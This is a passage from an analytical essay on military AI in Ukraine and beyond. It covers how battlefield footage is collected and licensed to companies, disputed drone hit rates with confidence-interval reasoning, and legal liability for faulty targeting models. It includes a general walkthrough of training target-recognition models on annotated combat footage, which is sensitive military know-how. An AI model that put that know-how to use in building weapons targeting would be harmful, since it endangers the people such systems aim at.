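The companies Loewenstein describes also sell abroad. The New Republic's *Israel Arms the World's Autocrats* describes a "field-proven" sales pitch for equipment that Israel first used in the blockade of Gaza and the occupation of the West Bank. NSO Group, an Israeli company founded by veterans of the army's signals intelligence unit, sold its phone-hacking software Pegasus to governments including those of Mexico, Morocco, Uganda and Saudi Arabia, which used it against their critics. The targets included Mexican journalists, who had nothing to do with the conflict in which the industry behind Pegasus developed.

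Ukraine's data may be reused abroad in the same way. Ukraine has agreed to let British companies train AI on its combat footage, and Rozouvan (2026) reports in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* that Britain is considering using Ukrainian battlefield data to identify targets. A model trained on footage of Russian soldiers could then be used to identify other people as targets.

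Whether this wrongs anyone depends on the buyer. Ukraine also exports drones that shoot down Iranian drones, and nobody in the Gulf is worse off because Ukrainians refined them in combat. Pegasus did harm because governments used it against journalists, and it would have done the same harm if its makers had developed it far from any conflict. Loewenstein accepts that demand for such tools would continue if NSO shut down. Testing under occupation adds an objection to rewarding the seller, because a buyer who pays extra for that record gives the occupier a reason to keep producing such records.

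### Who answers for a faulty model

Many people contribute when a targeting model marks the wrong man. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (Radeljić, 2026) lists algorithm designers, data engineers, military controllers and political leaders, and argues that none of them is fully responsible for the decision, so a state can blame an "error" for deaths that its own choices made likely. Ordinary bombing also involves many people, but a commander can look again at a photograph he misread, while he can't see why a model gave a man a high score.

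Some legal standards do apply to companies. Albanese relies on the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights, which distinguish between causing a harm, contributing to it and being directly linked to it. Under these principles, making checks doesn't by itself clear a company of responsibility. Executives can also face criminal charges if they knowingly contribute to crimes, and American judges convicted managers of the German chemical company I.G. Farben on a similar basis after the Second World War. But the guiding principles aren't legally binding, and such convictions are rare enough that critics still cite a case from the 1940s.

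Civil suits are no more likely to succeed in the United States, where many of the companies are based. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Relatives of some of the dead sued the government and the companies behind Aegis, the ship's partly automated air-defence system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). It reasoned that the law imposes no duty of reasonable care towards people the military directs force against in combat, and it extended that protection to the companies. In 1988 the Supreme Court had also shielded contractors from many lawsuits over defective designs if the government had approved the specifications. Critics who say that nobody is liable for a faulty model are therefore close to right about American courts.

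Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, argue that developers are morally responsible for uses of their systems that they could reasonably have foreseen, even if they did not intend them. They give the example of a freely available language model from EleutherAI, a research group, which Palantir adapted for a demonstration of its battlefield assistant. They think developers can reduce their responsibility by testing for military uses, hiding identifying marks in a model's weights so that others can trace it, and monitoring how people use it. They leave out systems designed for war, but the case against those is simpler because the makers intended the use.

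### Depending on the company

By February 2024, two years after Ukraine began accepting whatever help companies offered, at least 18 American technology companies were supporting the country. In *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues (2025) argue that this support changes who controls a war. Armies used to define a problem and ask for bids. Now, they say, a software company tells the army what its battlefield ought to look like, sells it the tools, and keeps control of the code and data systems that commanders rely on. They also question whether officers can judge products that companies market so heavily.

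The critics' strongest argument is that if a company's value depends on how well it seems to do in a war, its interests may differ from those of the government it serves. It has little reason, for instance, to publicise a failure that the army would badly like to know about. A supplier can also refuse a government's request, as Elon Musk did in 2022 when Ukraine asked him to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Schwarz adds that if armies give up their claim to the intellectual property in what they buy, a supplier could hold them to ransom or lock them into its services for years.

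Bienvenue and colleagues themselves give the main counter-example, Delta, which Ukraine developed partly to keep control. A government with enough engineers can win back some independence even during a war, but poorer governments, or ones with fewer programmers, might not manage it. Dependence weakens the protection that Ukrainians do have, though it isn't a wrong against test subjects in the way that a forced face scan is. Ukraine's government consents on its people's behalf, and it will find it harder to refuse a company's next request for data if it can't fight without that company's software.

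### Learning from people being killed

The recordings that Ukraine has opened to allied companies include people's last moments. DroneXL (2026) describes drones diving on vehicles as the drivers swerve, and soldiers leaping out of trenches and throwing things at the drone. This footage is valuable to engineers because it shows how frightened people try to get away, which test-range footage of a parked truck cannot, and a model trained on enough of it can learn to follow them.

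In a passage on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website, Catherine Connolly of the coalition Stop Killer Robots asked how anyone can know a system's accuracy unless it has already been "trained and tested on people". She meant this as an accusation, but it also fairly describes the engineering problem.

Defenders can answer that armies have always studied film of their battles, that the strikes were lawful acts of defence, and that deleting the video would bring nobody back. This separates the archive from data from criminal experiments, where collecting the data was a crime. A model trained on more footage of real combat might also be better at telling a soldier from a farmer. These are good reasons to allow the practice, but they don't justify every use of the archive. The Geneva Conventions protect prisoners from public curiosity and require respect for the dead, but they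 offer little guidance on training data.

The labeling of the footage is more worrying than the viewing of it. Ukraine's reward system confirms that a drone hit its target, but a hit can be confirmed without anyone checking whether the man had just dropped his rifle. If engineers treat confirmed hits as correct answers, a model could learn from unlawful strikes as readily as from lawful ones, and its training data would include few examples of people who tried to surrender to a drone and survived. Reviewers could remove doubtful clips and add examples in which the right answer is to break off the attack, but a company buying footage to improve accuracy has little commercial reason to pay for that.

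Ukrainian officials address a different concern, automated targeting without human oversight. UNITED24 Media reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross, the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, strongly opposes such targeting, and that Fedorov relies on keeping a "human in the loop". The Hornet's unconfirmed attacks already weaken that assurance.

### What the law of war covers

Companies and governments can reply to most of this that the law of war protects civilians whether or not a company is learning from the fighting. Attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and take feasible precautions. Israel and the United States have not ratified the 1977 treaty that sets out these rules in full, but they accept the core of them. Palantir told Albanese that it supports its customers' defence work "in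 accordance with domestic, international, and humanitarian law". On this view, a strike is no more or less wrong because a company learned from it.

For strikes on soldiers, this reply is largely right. It is weaker for everything else in a field trial. The rules on attacks don't govern a face scan at a checkpoint, the sale of a video archive or the export of a tool to a government that will use it on journalists. The Fourth Geneva Convention does forbid scientific experiments on people under occupation, but only as part of a ban on measures that cause physical suffering or extermination. A court would probably not apply that ban to software that happens to improve as soldiers use it.

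Even for strikes, the law judges a commander by what he could reasonably have known when he attacked. The company that made a new model may know far more than he does about how often it fails, but the company did not order the strike. The law also judges proportionality one attack at a time. A 10 percent error rate looks tolerable to an officer considering one name, but across 37,000 names it means thousands of people wrongly identified. States that review the legality of new weapons do so before using them, so their reviews miss the later versions of a model that engineers retrain at the front every week.

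## The case that "combat-proven" shows little about a product

Sceptics doubt that war reveals whether a product works. A buyer of a "combat-proven" product can often establish only that soldiers took it to a war. The buyer sees the strikes that the seller chose to film and rarely hears about the drones that crashed or stayed in a storeroom. Defenders of field trials and many of their critics assume that war does show whether a product works, and disagree about whether the lesson is worth the harm to people nearby.

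An honest company with a mediocre drone can end up with an impressive combat record because of how armies and companies collect and publish results.

### Combat use and a designed trial

Suppose an army wants to know whether a new strike drone is better than the one it already flies. In a designed trial, the testers would decide in advance what counts as a hit and how many drones to launch. They would choose the model for each flight at random, so that only chance could give one model better crews, clearer weather or easier targets. They would count every attempt, including drones that failed to take off, and report the result, whatever it was.

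Combat use usually has no comparison group. When a new drone hits a truck, nobody learns whether a model at a tenth of the price would have hit it too. Conditions also change from one flight to the next. DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) describes a crew near Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine that chose its day by wind, rain and cloud but had to abort when it lost the clear sky. The crew hit a truck on its next deployment and credited the better weather. If it had flown a different model the second time, that model would probably have got the credit.

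Combat results mostly stay secret. In Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* (November 2025), Ukraine's armed forces decline to discuss how Anduril's drones perform, citing laws on state secrets. The secrecy is reasonable, since a published hit rate would help Russian engineers work out which jamming is effective. But it leaves the seller as the main source of public information, and sellers tend to publish large totals. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, said in March 2025 that the company's Altius drones had destroyed "hundreds of millions of dollars worth" of Russian targets. Mathews (2025), in *Shield AI took its drones from the ‘Batcave’ to the battlefield*, gives a figure of about $400 million for weapons that drones from Shield AI, another American company, have helped destroy. Without the number of drones launched and lost, neither total shows how good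 the drones are.

### What small numbers hide

If a crew launches ten drones and hits four targets, the drone's true hit rate could be far from 40 percent. The true rate is the share of launches that would hit over thousands of attempts in the same conditions. Its 95 percent range, given four hits in ten, runs from about 12 to 74 percent. If the true rate were at the lower end, four or more hits in ten would happen only 2.5 percent of the time, and if it were at the upper end, four or fewer would be just as rare. The crew therefore can't tell from ten launches whether the drone hits about one time in eight or nearly three times in four. Forty hits in a hundred launches would narrow the range to about 30 to 50 percent, which is precise enough for many purchasing decisions.

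Both ranges are correct only if launches are independent and equally likely to succeed. In a war, one new jammer can ruin a whole day's flights, so the real uncertainty is larger.

This caution protects companies as well as buyers. Militarnyi's *WELT*, which summarizes an investigation by the German newspaper of that name, cites a Ukrainian document on the HX-2, a strike drone made by the Munich company Helsing. The drone hit its target in five of 14 cases, or 36 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for that result is roughly 13 to 65 percent, so the drone's true hit rate might have been 50 percent.

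Suppose a drone's true hit rate is 30 percent and its maker gives it to twenty units, each of which launches ten. Any one unit has about a 4.7 percent chance of scoring six or more hits. The chance that none of the twenty does so is 0.953 to the twentieth power, or about 38 percent, which leaves a 62 percent chance that at least one unit can truthfully report a hit rate of 60 percent or better. The company can then name that unit and show its videos in an entirely truthful advertisement. If the same unit launched ten more drones, it should expect three hits. The other nineteen units' results would correct the impression, but the company has no duty to publish them.

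### American drones under jamming

Some of the sceptics' earliest evidence came from American drones in Ukraine. According to the Kyiv Independent's summary of an April 2024 Wall Street Journal report, drone executives, Ukrainian officials and former US defence officials described small American drones as expensive, glitchy and hard to repair. Russian jamming sent them off course. Adam Bry, chief executive of Skydio, which had supplied hundreds of them, said American drones had a reputation in Ukraine for not working as well as other systems. He told the Journal that Skydio's were "not a very successful platform on the front lines", according to DroneXL (2024).

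In June 2024 Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, testified to Congress, where he reportedly mentioned Ukraine 65 times and promoted features the company had developed from Ukrainian feedback. His testimony may have been accurate, since a company can learn a great deal from a drone that fails. But it gave a much rosier picture than the electronic-warfare tests held in Ukraine that March. In those tests, a newer Skydio model coped with radio jamming and with false satellite coordinates, but failed against several such measures at once.

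Early in the war, Anduril sent Ukraine about 40 Ghosts, reconnaissance drones that look like miniature helicopters. Four people told Reuters that the Ghosts struggled against Russian electronic warfare and frustrated soldiers. One person with direct knowledge said the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite navigation jamming could disrupt its flight plans. Anduril's spokeswoman replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming at the time.

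In 2023 Anduril sent Ukraine about 100 Altius drones, which can do surveillance or carry munitions. The drones lost communication and missed their targets, and Ukraine's security service, the SSU, stopped using them in 2024, according to Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. In November 2025 two Altius drones crashed in US Air Force tests at Eglin in Florida, one after falling 8,000 feet. On the day of the tests, the Pentagon announced another Altius purchase worth up to $50 million.

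Some evidence points the other way. Britain announced a £30 million contract in March 2025 to supply Ukraine with more Altius drones for use in the Black Sea, and its defence ministry told Reuters that the Ukrainian Navy was satisfied with them. The ministry was defending its own purchase, but it could well be right. A drone that fails over heavily jammed trenches may do much better over open water, so a combat record from one part of a war doesn't necessarily apply to another. Militarnyi's *In the U.S., a Black Hawk Helicopter Deployed a Swarm* (2026) describes an August 2026 demonstration in which the larger Altius-700 found targets and shared data as a group, but it took place in the United States with no enemy present.

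### Helsing's HF-1 and HX-2

Helsing's drones have an unusually full public record, but most of it is disputed. In 2024 the company agreed to supply Ukraine with 4,000 HF-1 strike drones, made with a Ukrainian partner. By April 2025 Ukrainian soldiers were complaining that the software cost too much and did less than the software on far cheaper drones, according to Militarnyi's *Bloomberg summarizes the criticism of Helsing drones*. But Maksym Sheremet, who founded a drone laboratory in Kyiv, said the software had problems but was working really well and could hit targets up to 75 kilometres away.

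In January 2026 Bloomberg reported on a German defence ministry presentation from the previous November, and the Kyiv Post gives the details. Helsing had delivered about half of the HF-1s, and some 40 percent of those were still in Ukraine's inventory. The companies and governments involved were switching the contract to the newer HX-2, but only 25 percent of the HX-2s could launch in front-line tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment. Both models also lacked the AI components needed to find targets by camera and guide themselves in flight. If the presentation was accurate, those early deployments did not test the AI that Helsing is known for.

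Germany did not plan to order more Helsing drones until Ukraine showed interest, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026). In a statement the same day, Helsing (2026) said the unit that tested the HX-2 had asked for more than 1,000 additional drones, more than six units had made requests, and Ukraine had approved the drone for front-line use. The German ministry said its management had neither reviewed nor approved the presentation.

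The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Three of Bloomberg's sources blamed the failed launches on mechanical problems with the catapult, and a unit might well want 1,000 more of a drone that hits hard once its catapult is fixed. The hit rate also depends on whether it includes drones that never take off. If a quarter of the drones take off and 36 percent of those hit something, only 9 percent of the drones that soldiers unpack reach a target. A company that counts only the drones that take off and a soldier who counts every drone unpacked could honestly report very different hit rates for the same drone.

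When DW's reporter watched a crew fly the HX-2, its motor failed to start on the first attempt and the drone had trouble connecting to its ground station. It eventually took off, but the crew aborted the flight. The soldiers liked its speed and agility. They said its software could find targets but couldn't tell whether a target was already destroyed, and that jamming still affected the drone. They knew of other shortcomings that they didn't want to make public.

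Helsing told DW, in a report published in July 2026, that too few HX-2 drones had flown at the front for a "fundamental assessment" of their performance in war. Weeks earlier, a Helsing representative had described the HX-2 to UNITED24 Media as "Ukraine-proven".

Published hit rates for the HX-2 range from 36 to 100 percent. Kohanets and Frolova's *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate* reports one given by Carsten Breuer, Germany's most senior soldier. DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine* describes a film by state-owned media in which soldiers of Ukraine's 59th Brigade gave another. Großwald's *US Army Evaluates Helsing’s HX-2 Loitering Munition at Project Flytrap in Lithuania* has results from an American exercise, and Rozouvan's *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (2026) reports what Helsing told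 Rozouvan about a European Defence Agency trial in Portugal.

| Setting | Result | Who gave the figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian front, 2025 | 5 hits in 14 | Ukrainian document | Militarnyi |
| German tests, 2025 | More than 90% | German military chief | Kohanets and Frolova |
| Tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya | Close to 100% | Helsing | Helsing |
| Ukrainian front, 59th Brigade | About 80% of launched drones | Soldiers, on state media | DraftIDF |
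| Exercise in Lithuania, 2026 | 15 hits and 2 near misses in 17 flights | US Army | Großwald |
| Trial in Portugal, autumn 2026 | 100% | Helsing | Rozouvan |

Only two of the six results include the number of attempts. The 95 percent range for 15 hits in 17 is about 64 to 99 percent, which barely overlaps with the range for five in 14, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Helsing may have improved the drone in the meantime, or the American exercise may have been easier than the front even though it included jamming. I suspect both, but the published figures aren't enough to tell how much each contributed.

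In October 2026 a defence industry source told Rozouvan that Ukrainian forces had flown thousands of HX-2 missions in the past year. The source also said that demand was growing among units near the Russian border, where the Starlink satellite service is unavailable, and that some soldiers praised the HX-2 for hitting targets near Donetsk that other drones can't reach because Russia jams Starlink there. A hit rate from those missions would settle most of the argument about the HX-2, but neither Helsing nor Ukraine has published one.

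### Stark's four misses

In October 2025, the Virtus strike drone made by Stark, a German start-up founded in 2024, missed on all four attempts in British and German trials, according to DroneXL (2025). Stark brought four drones to the British trial in Kenya and launched two, according to Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark*. Both missed "considerably", and one battery apparently caught fire in mid-air. Helsing hit five targets in the British trial and 17 in the German one, according to Jalopnik's *Peter Thiel-Funded War Drone Demonstration Goes Up In Flames (Literally)*.

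Days later, Germany was still planning to give Stark, Helsing and the established arms maker Rheinmetall contracts of about €300 million each, according to DroneXL's *Germany Awards $950M Drone Contract Despite Disastrous Test Results* (2025). Four misses are also a small sample. A drone that hits half the time would have a one-in-sixteen chance of missing four times in a row. But a wide miss and a burning battery are more informative than the count, because they point to faults that engineers can find.

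Thirteen months later, both the Virtus and the HX-2 passed live-fire trials run by the German military (Höller, 2026, *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*). The testers checked whether the drones reliably hit their targets and whether the warheads worked on impact. The tests were much closer to a designed trial than anything at the front, but the procurement office didn't disclose how many shots it fired or how many hit.

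Even when a trial's pass mark is published, passing may show little about the product. In a Ukrainian trial of automatic guidance, each team needed two hits in up to three attempts, and six of seven companies passed. A drone that hits its target half the time would have a 50% chance of passing.

### Failure and correction

Companies reply that the purpose of testing is to find failures and correct them. "We do fail … a lot," Anduril wrote in a post after the Reuters investigation, according to Chomsky in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. It said that more than 200 engineers run thousands of tests a year, and that journalists had picked out a handful of bad ones. Brian Schimpf, its chief executive, told Semafor that bad press is "what happens when you disrupt an industry". In its post, Anduril also admitted that the Altius and Ghost had struggled early in Ukraine,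 when electronic warfare cut many drones' hit rates to 10 or 15 percent. Its engineers then worked alongside Ukrainian units and redesigned the Ghost as the Ghost X.

Many people in the industry agree, including competitors of Stark who defended it to Resilience Media, although those competitors also gain if buyers forgive failures. An official at Britain's defence ministry welcomed the Kenyan trial as a change from "claims of success that are not always easily verified". Nicholas Nelson, a defence investor, was less forgiving and thought "fake it till you make it" could be dangerous in this field. Ukrainian soldiers told Resilience Media that people can die when new equipment works worse than what it replaces.

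The reply defends the companies' engineering well, but it also supports the sceptics' main point. If the first version of a product normally fails in a war, its use there does not show that it works. The evidence has to come from how the corrected version performs, preferably as reported by someone outside the company.

The Ghost X only partly passes this test. Anduril delivered it to the front in December 2023 and says it met new performance standards in Ukraine and in the US government's electronic-warfare tests. In January 2025 a Ghost X spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during an American exercise at Hohenfels, Germany. Anduril blamed a rotor fault and said it had fixed it. A US Army spokesman told Reuters that the drone had shown "strong performance" in cold, heat and high altitude, but that its power management needed work in extreme cold.

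Anduril also says that a brigade with the Ghost X performed "300 percent more effectively" against the opposing force than units without it. A comparison group is rare in this business, but the company doesn't explain how effectiveness was measured. The other units may have differed in skill or had no similar drone. The Ghost X looks like a useful reconnaissance drone for the US Army, but the public evidence that it withstands Russian jamming comes from its maker.

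Shield AI has a better case, because its V-BAT surveillance drone faced a defined test after it was corrected, and the evidence came from the customer. The first V-BATs the company sent to Ukraine couldn't operate where Russia jammed communications and satellite navigation. Its engineers spent about eight months adding Hivemind, the company's autonomy software. In summer 2024 the new version went through a two-day test against seven jammers. It then flew a 60-mile mission in jammed airspace and spotted a Russian air-defence system, which the Ukrainians hit with a rocket. Mathews saw Ukrainian documents that recorded both the test and the mission as successes.

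Even this story grew when it was retold. Shield AI's president, Brandon Tseng, described what seems to be the same mission to GovExec (2024), and in the published version the drone found 11 Buk launchers. NATO's name for the Buk missile is SA-11, so the number may be a transcription error. The V-BAT's later record also comes from the company, which counted more than 35 missions and 200 Russian targets in 2025. With over 16 aircraft in Ukraine, that is only about two missions each, and Shield AI gave no figure for losses. Success in combat also doesn't rule out danger to a drone's own handlers. During a US Navy test in 2024, a V-BAT tipped over and its propeller cut off the tips of a sailor's fingers.

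Soldiers gave evidence for one of Helsing's corrections. Oleksandr Karpyuk, a senior sergeant in the unit that DW visited, said the HF-1 had performed poorly at first, Helsing had responded to feedback, and the drone had since hit more than half its targets around Pokrovsk. He didn't say how many flights that covered, but his account comes from someone who flies the drone rather than from the company selling it.

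### What would justify the label

A buyer of a cheap strike drone should want a count of every attempt to use a named version between stated dates, with each attempt counted from the moment the crew unpacks the drone. Someone other than the seller should do the counting and fix the length of the trial in advance, so that nobody can end it after a lucky week. The same crews should also fly the drone they would otherwise have used. To have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a drone that succeeds 30 percent of the time from one that succeeds 50 percent of the time, a trial needs about 93 launches of each.

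Ukraine could gather that many quickly, since it sent about a million drones to the front in 2024. Assigning one of two drones at random is hard to justify if crews already know which is better, but it is reasonable if they can't tell. Commanders could stop the trial once one model was clearly performing worse.

A V-BAT costs about $1 million, so nobody will launch a hundred of them to measure the loss rate. The test with seven jammers is a decent model for testing such aircraft, provided that the testers state the pass mark beforehand and repeat the test when Russia changes its jamming.

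Heavy use by soldiers is also evidence that a weapon works. Ukraine fired more than 10,000 Hornets into Russia in three months of 2026, most of them with AI guidance, according to *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). The report doesn't include a hit rate, and soldiers may choose a drone because it is available or has a long range. But armies rarely keep using a weapon on that scale if it doesn't work, so this is better evidence than the Pentagon's Altius order or Germany's plans for Stark, where the buyers weren't the ones flying the drones in the war.

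Secrecy makes combat results harder to share, but armies could show them to allied buyers in confidence or publish them for drone versions they no longer fly. The results would also need dates, because Russian jamming changes quickly.

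## What data firms take from a war and how long it stays useful

Recordings are the gain from a war that depends least on whether a firm's product worked, because engineers can learn as much from footage of a miss as from footage of a hit. Their value depends on who is allowed to use them and how quickly the war changes.

### What the war records

Many of Ukraine's recordings end up in Delta, the army's battlefield network. *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) lists drone video, satellet feeds, sensor readings and reports from front-line units among Delta's contents. The defence ministry counted about 105,800 drone hits in January 2026 and 257,264 in October. A hit means the drone struck its target, whether or not it destroyed it.

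The videos of these hits are a good start for training a model, because Brave1 specialists have already watched each one and confirmed what the drone hit. But crews earn points for hits and have little reason to upload misses, so the videos show few failed attacks. That is a problem for training software to learn which angle of attack works best, but it matters less for software that only has to recognise a truck.

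OCHI, a separate Ukrainian system, keeps much longer recordings. Its developers built it to show commanders video from all nearby drone crews on one screen, and only later realised that the stored footage could train AI, according to Gizmodo. By late 2024 it held two million hours and was growing by more than six terabytes a day. Most of that is probably fields, roads and tree lines with nobody in them. Engineers need such footage too, because a model trained on few empty fields may detect tanks where there are none.

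Ukraine also records sound and radio signals. Deborah Fairlamb, who invests in Ukrainian start-ups, told Euromaidan Press that Ukraine's information on electronic warfare was far more up to date than anyone in the West understood (*9,000 drones, terabytes a day*). In April 2026 the government adopted rules for trial purchases of new weapons that allow log files and intercepted radio traffic as evidence of how a product performed.

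Other militaries record a lot of data and keep little of it. American warships produce about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day, and the navy's surface forces save only a tiny share, according to their chief technology officer, quoted in Lawfare. So part of Ukraine's advantage comes from having built systems that save and sort what its soldiers see. An army at peace could build such systems too, but it would have no enemy to film.

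### How footage becomes a model

A target-recognition model usually learns from annotated images. Engineers start by extracting frames from video. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so they might keep one a second and discard the blurred ones. An annotator draws a box around each object and labels it as a tank, a soldier or a Shahed drone, and a colleague reviews the boxes.

The difficult cases are vehicles that are half hidden, disguised or already wrecked. Soldiers said Helsing's HX-2 couldn't tell a wreck from a working vehicle. A model can't learn to do that unless annotators have marked the difference.

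Training then repeats one step many times. The model predicts what is in a frame and where, and a program measures how far the prediction is from the annotator's answer and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error. Engineers hold back some frames to decide when to stop, and others for a final test. They need to keep all the frames from one flight in the same set. Otherwise the model will be tested on near-copies of frames it was trained on, and will score much better than it would over a new field.

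A useful score measures both the share of vehicles a model finds and the share of its alerts that are correct. Suppose the test footage contains 1,000 Russian vehicles. A model that raises 1,000 alerts, 700 of them correct, scores 70 percent on both. If it raises 7,000 alerts to find the same 700 vehicles, it still finds 70 percent of them, but nine in ten of its alerts are false.

Ukraine's defence ministry says in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that the country's own detection system processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70 percent of enemy targets in real time. The ministry doesn't say how many of the system's alerts are false. False alerts waste time if an operator checks each one, but they could get people killed if a drone attacks by itself after losing its radio link. The 70 percent figure may be too high, because the total would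 leave out any target hidden well enough to fool the human reviewers.

Annotation is the expensive part. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard who uses the name Walrus told Euromaidan Press that the hard part is getting enough properly labelled and cleaned data, and that in his experience label quality matters far more than model quality. If an annotator spent one minute on each frame, five million frames would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for about 42 people. A well-funded company could pay for that. The ministry says it is "virtually impossible" for private companies to build a comparable dataset, and the obstacle is probably getting the footage.

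Data collected for one job may also work poorly for another. A second National Guard developer pointed out that spotting a Shahed at long range differs from tracking a small quadcopter at 200 metres, and that thermal tracking at night differs from ordinary video by day. Brian Streem, whose company Vermeer makes drones that navigate by matching images of the terrain, thinks a team of AI engineers given the whole archive would mostly wonder what to do with it.

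### The Dataroom and Avengers Labs

Ukraine opened the Brave1 Dataroom in January 2026. In *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes it as a secure environment, built on Palantir's software, where companies train and test their own models. It started with visual and thermal images of aerial targets, especially Shahed drones, because Ukraine wanted interceptor drones that could find and destroy them without a pilot. Gosselin-Malo (2026) reports in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* that Ukraine's top commander said that month that Russia could build more than 400 Shahed-type drones a day and planned to reach 1,000.

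Only Ukrainian developers who pass a security check may use the Dataroom. More than 100 companies had access by June, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. The images come from different sensors, in different weather and at different times of day, which should help a model trained on clear afternoons work on foggy nights.

Avengers Labs is larger and covers the ground war as well. The team behind Delta built it around five million annotated frames, most of them from Delta, showing tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and aircraft. Some reports mistakenly call these five million videos. At 30 frames a second, five million consecutive frames would make about 46 hours of film, while the two million hours in OCHI would come to more than 200 billion frames. The annotated collection is still much more useful to a company that wants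 to train a model immediately.

The legal basis is a cabinet resolution of 12 March 2026. *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector* (2026), by the Ukrainian law firm Asters, summarises it. A company applies to the ministry and shows that it has no ties to Russia and is under no sanctions. The ministry has 30 days to review the proposal. The company then signs an agreement that sets the territory and length of permitted use, as well as terms on confidentiality, monitoring and liability. The permission is never exclusive. Ukrainian companies pay nothing, while an agreement with a foreign company may include a fee. Foreign defence ministries can also get access.

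The resolution forbids anyone to extract or copy the footage. Developers instead send their training and validation code to the platform, where it runs on the footage, according to United24 Media. This keeps the archive under the ministry's control, and a leak at a start-up can't expose where Ukrainian units were. But engineers who can't freely browse the footage will find it harder to see why their model mistakes other objects for weapons.

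### What Britain agreed

Allies had been asking for such data for some time. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) dates the opening to 12 March, the day of the resolution. In April, Ukraine announced a data partnership with Germany that covers Delta and other military systems (Antoniuk, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, 2026). Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Avengers Labs itself.

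Britain and Ukraine signed an AI partnership in Kyiv on 24 August 2026. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* calls the platform a "goldmine of battlefield data" and says thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors feed it. In return, Britain offers the help of its universities, researchers and technology companies, a vague promise compared with five million frames. The agreement, published as the UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent*, is also general. It commits the two sides to respect each other's control over data, protect intellectual property and follow their own export rules, but states that it creates no legally binding obligations.

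A month later the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform, especially for technology that works when communications are poor or satellite navigation is unavailable. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that Ukraine anonymises the data and releases them after a delay to protect soldiers still fighting. British companies therefore train on data that are slightly behind current conditions at the front.

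Three British start-ups, Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral, had already begun pilot projects by August. The first product combines Ukrainian data with British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor. The government planned to install it at a British defence site to guard against "protestors and hostile actors", and airports, prisons and railways might follow. Critics worry that tools developed in one conflict will be turned on other people, and this is an early example, although a sensor that detects someone near a fence is far from being a weapon.

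### Who owns the trained model

Firms take the trained model off the platform, but the footage stays there. Most of the commercial value is in the model, so who owns it matters more than the ban on copying the footage.

The New York Times reported in November 2026, in an article translated into Russian by the Belarusian site Charter97, that Ukraine provides the recordings for free in exchange for licences that let its armed forces use the resulting technology. Because Ukraine receives a licence, the developer presumably owns the model. Ukraine gets drone software without paying to develop it, and the company gets a product trained on combat recordings that it may be able to sell to other armies. Kyiv hopes to field fully autonomous weapons in 2027, which would make such licences valuable to it.

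Much of the bargain is still unclear. Asters' list of what each agreement must settle includes territory, duration and payment but not ownership of the model. The territorial limit could stop a company from selling its model in the Gulf, for example, or it could apply only to use of the platform. Public accounts also don't establish whether Ukraine's licences cover later versions or whether Ukraine gets a share of sales abroad. Even less is public about the Dataroom's terms. Public releases do not specify its data rights or commercial terms, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software* (2026), so outsiders can't tell whether Palantir gets anything from hosting more than 100 companies' work besides goodwill and a close view of what Ukrainian developers need.

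Accounts of the money also differ. When Ukraine opened its data in March, Macaulay (2026) noted in *How Ukraine is transforming its battlefield data* that it was unclear how the country would charge for it. MIT Technology Review's *戦場映像がAI訓練に、ウクライナ戦争が生んだ「新たな金脈」* (2026), the Japanese edition of its September report on the trade, describes the data as a source of funds for a country at war. The New York Times describes an exchange without payment. Both could be right, since the March resolution allows either, but Ukraine would gain little from a licence for a model that never reaches the front.

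MIT Technology Review also reports that no authority yet regulates this market, though Ukraine regulates its own platform through sanctions checks, monitoring and export permits. Those rules protect Ukraine's interests as the supplier but do little for the people in the footage, and they don't cover collections that private companies assemble and sell.

The clearest case is Enabled Intelligence, an American start-up that offers customers a library called EView, which includes Ukrainian drone video. EView also covers infrared and radar images and foreign-language audio, according to RBC-Ukraine. The company's founder, Peter Kant, promoted the new footage as "real — not simulated, not a controlled environment". *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI* (Zavadska, 2026) reports that NATO and Ukrainian users can get access, and *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone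 footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) lists targeting by drone swarms among the purposes. The Ukrainian footage totals more than half a million hours, about a quarter of what OCHI held in late 2024. A comparison with Avengers Labs would need to account for how much of the footage is labelled, because an hour of unlabelled video may be worth less to a small company than a hundred well-labelled frames.

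### How quickly the data age

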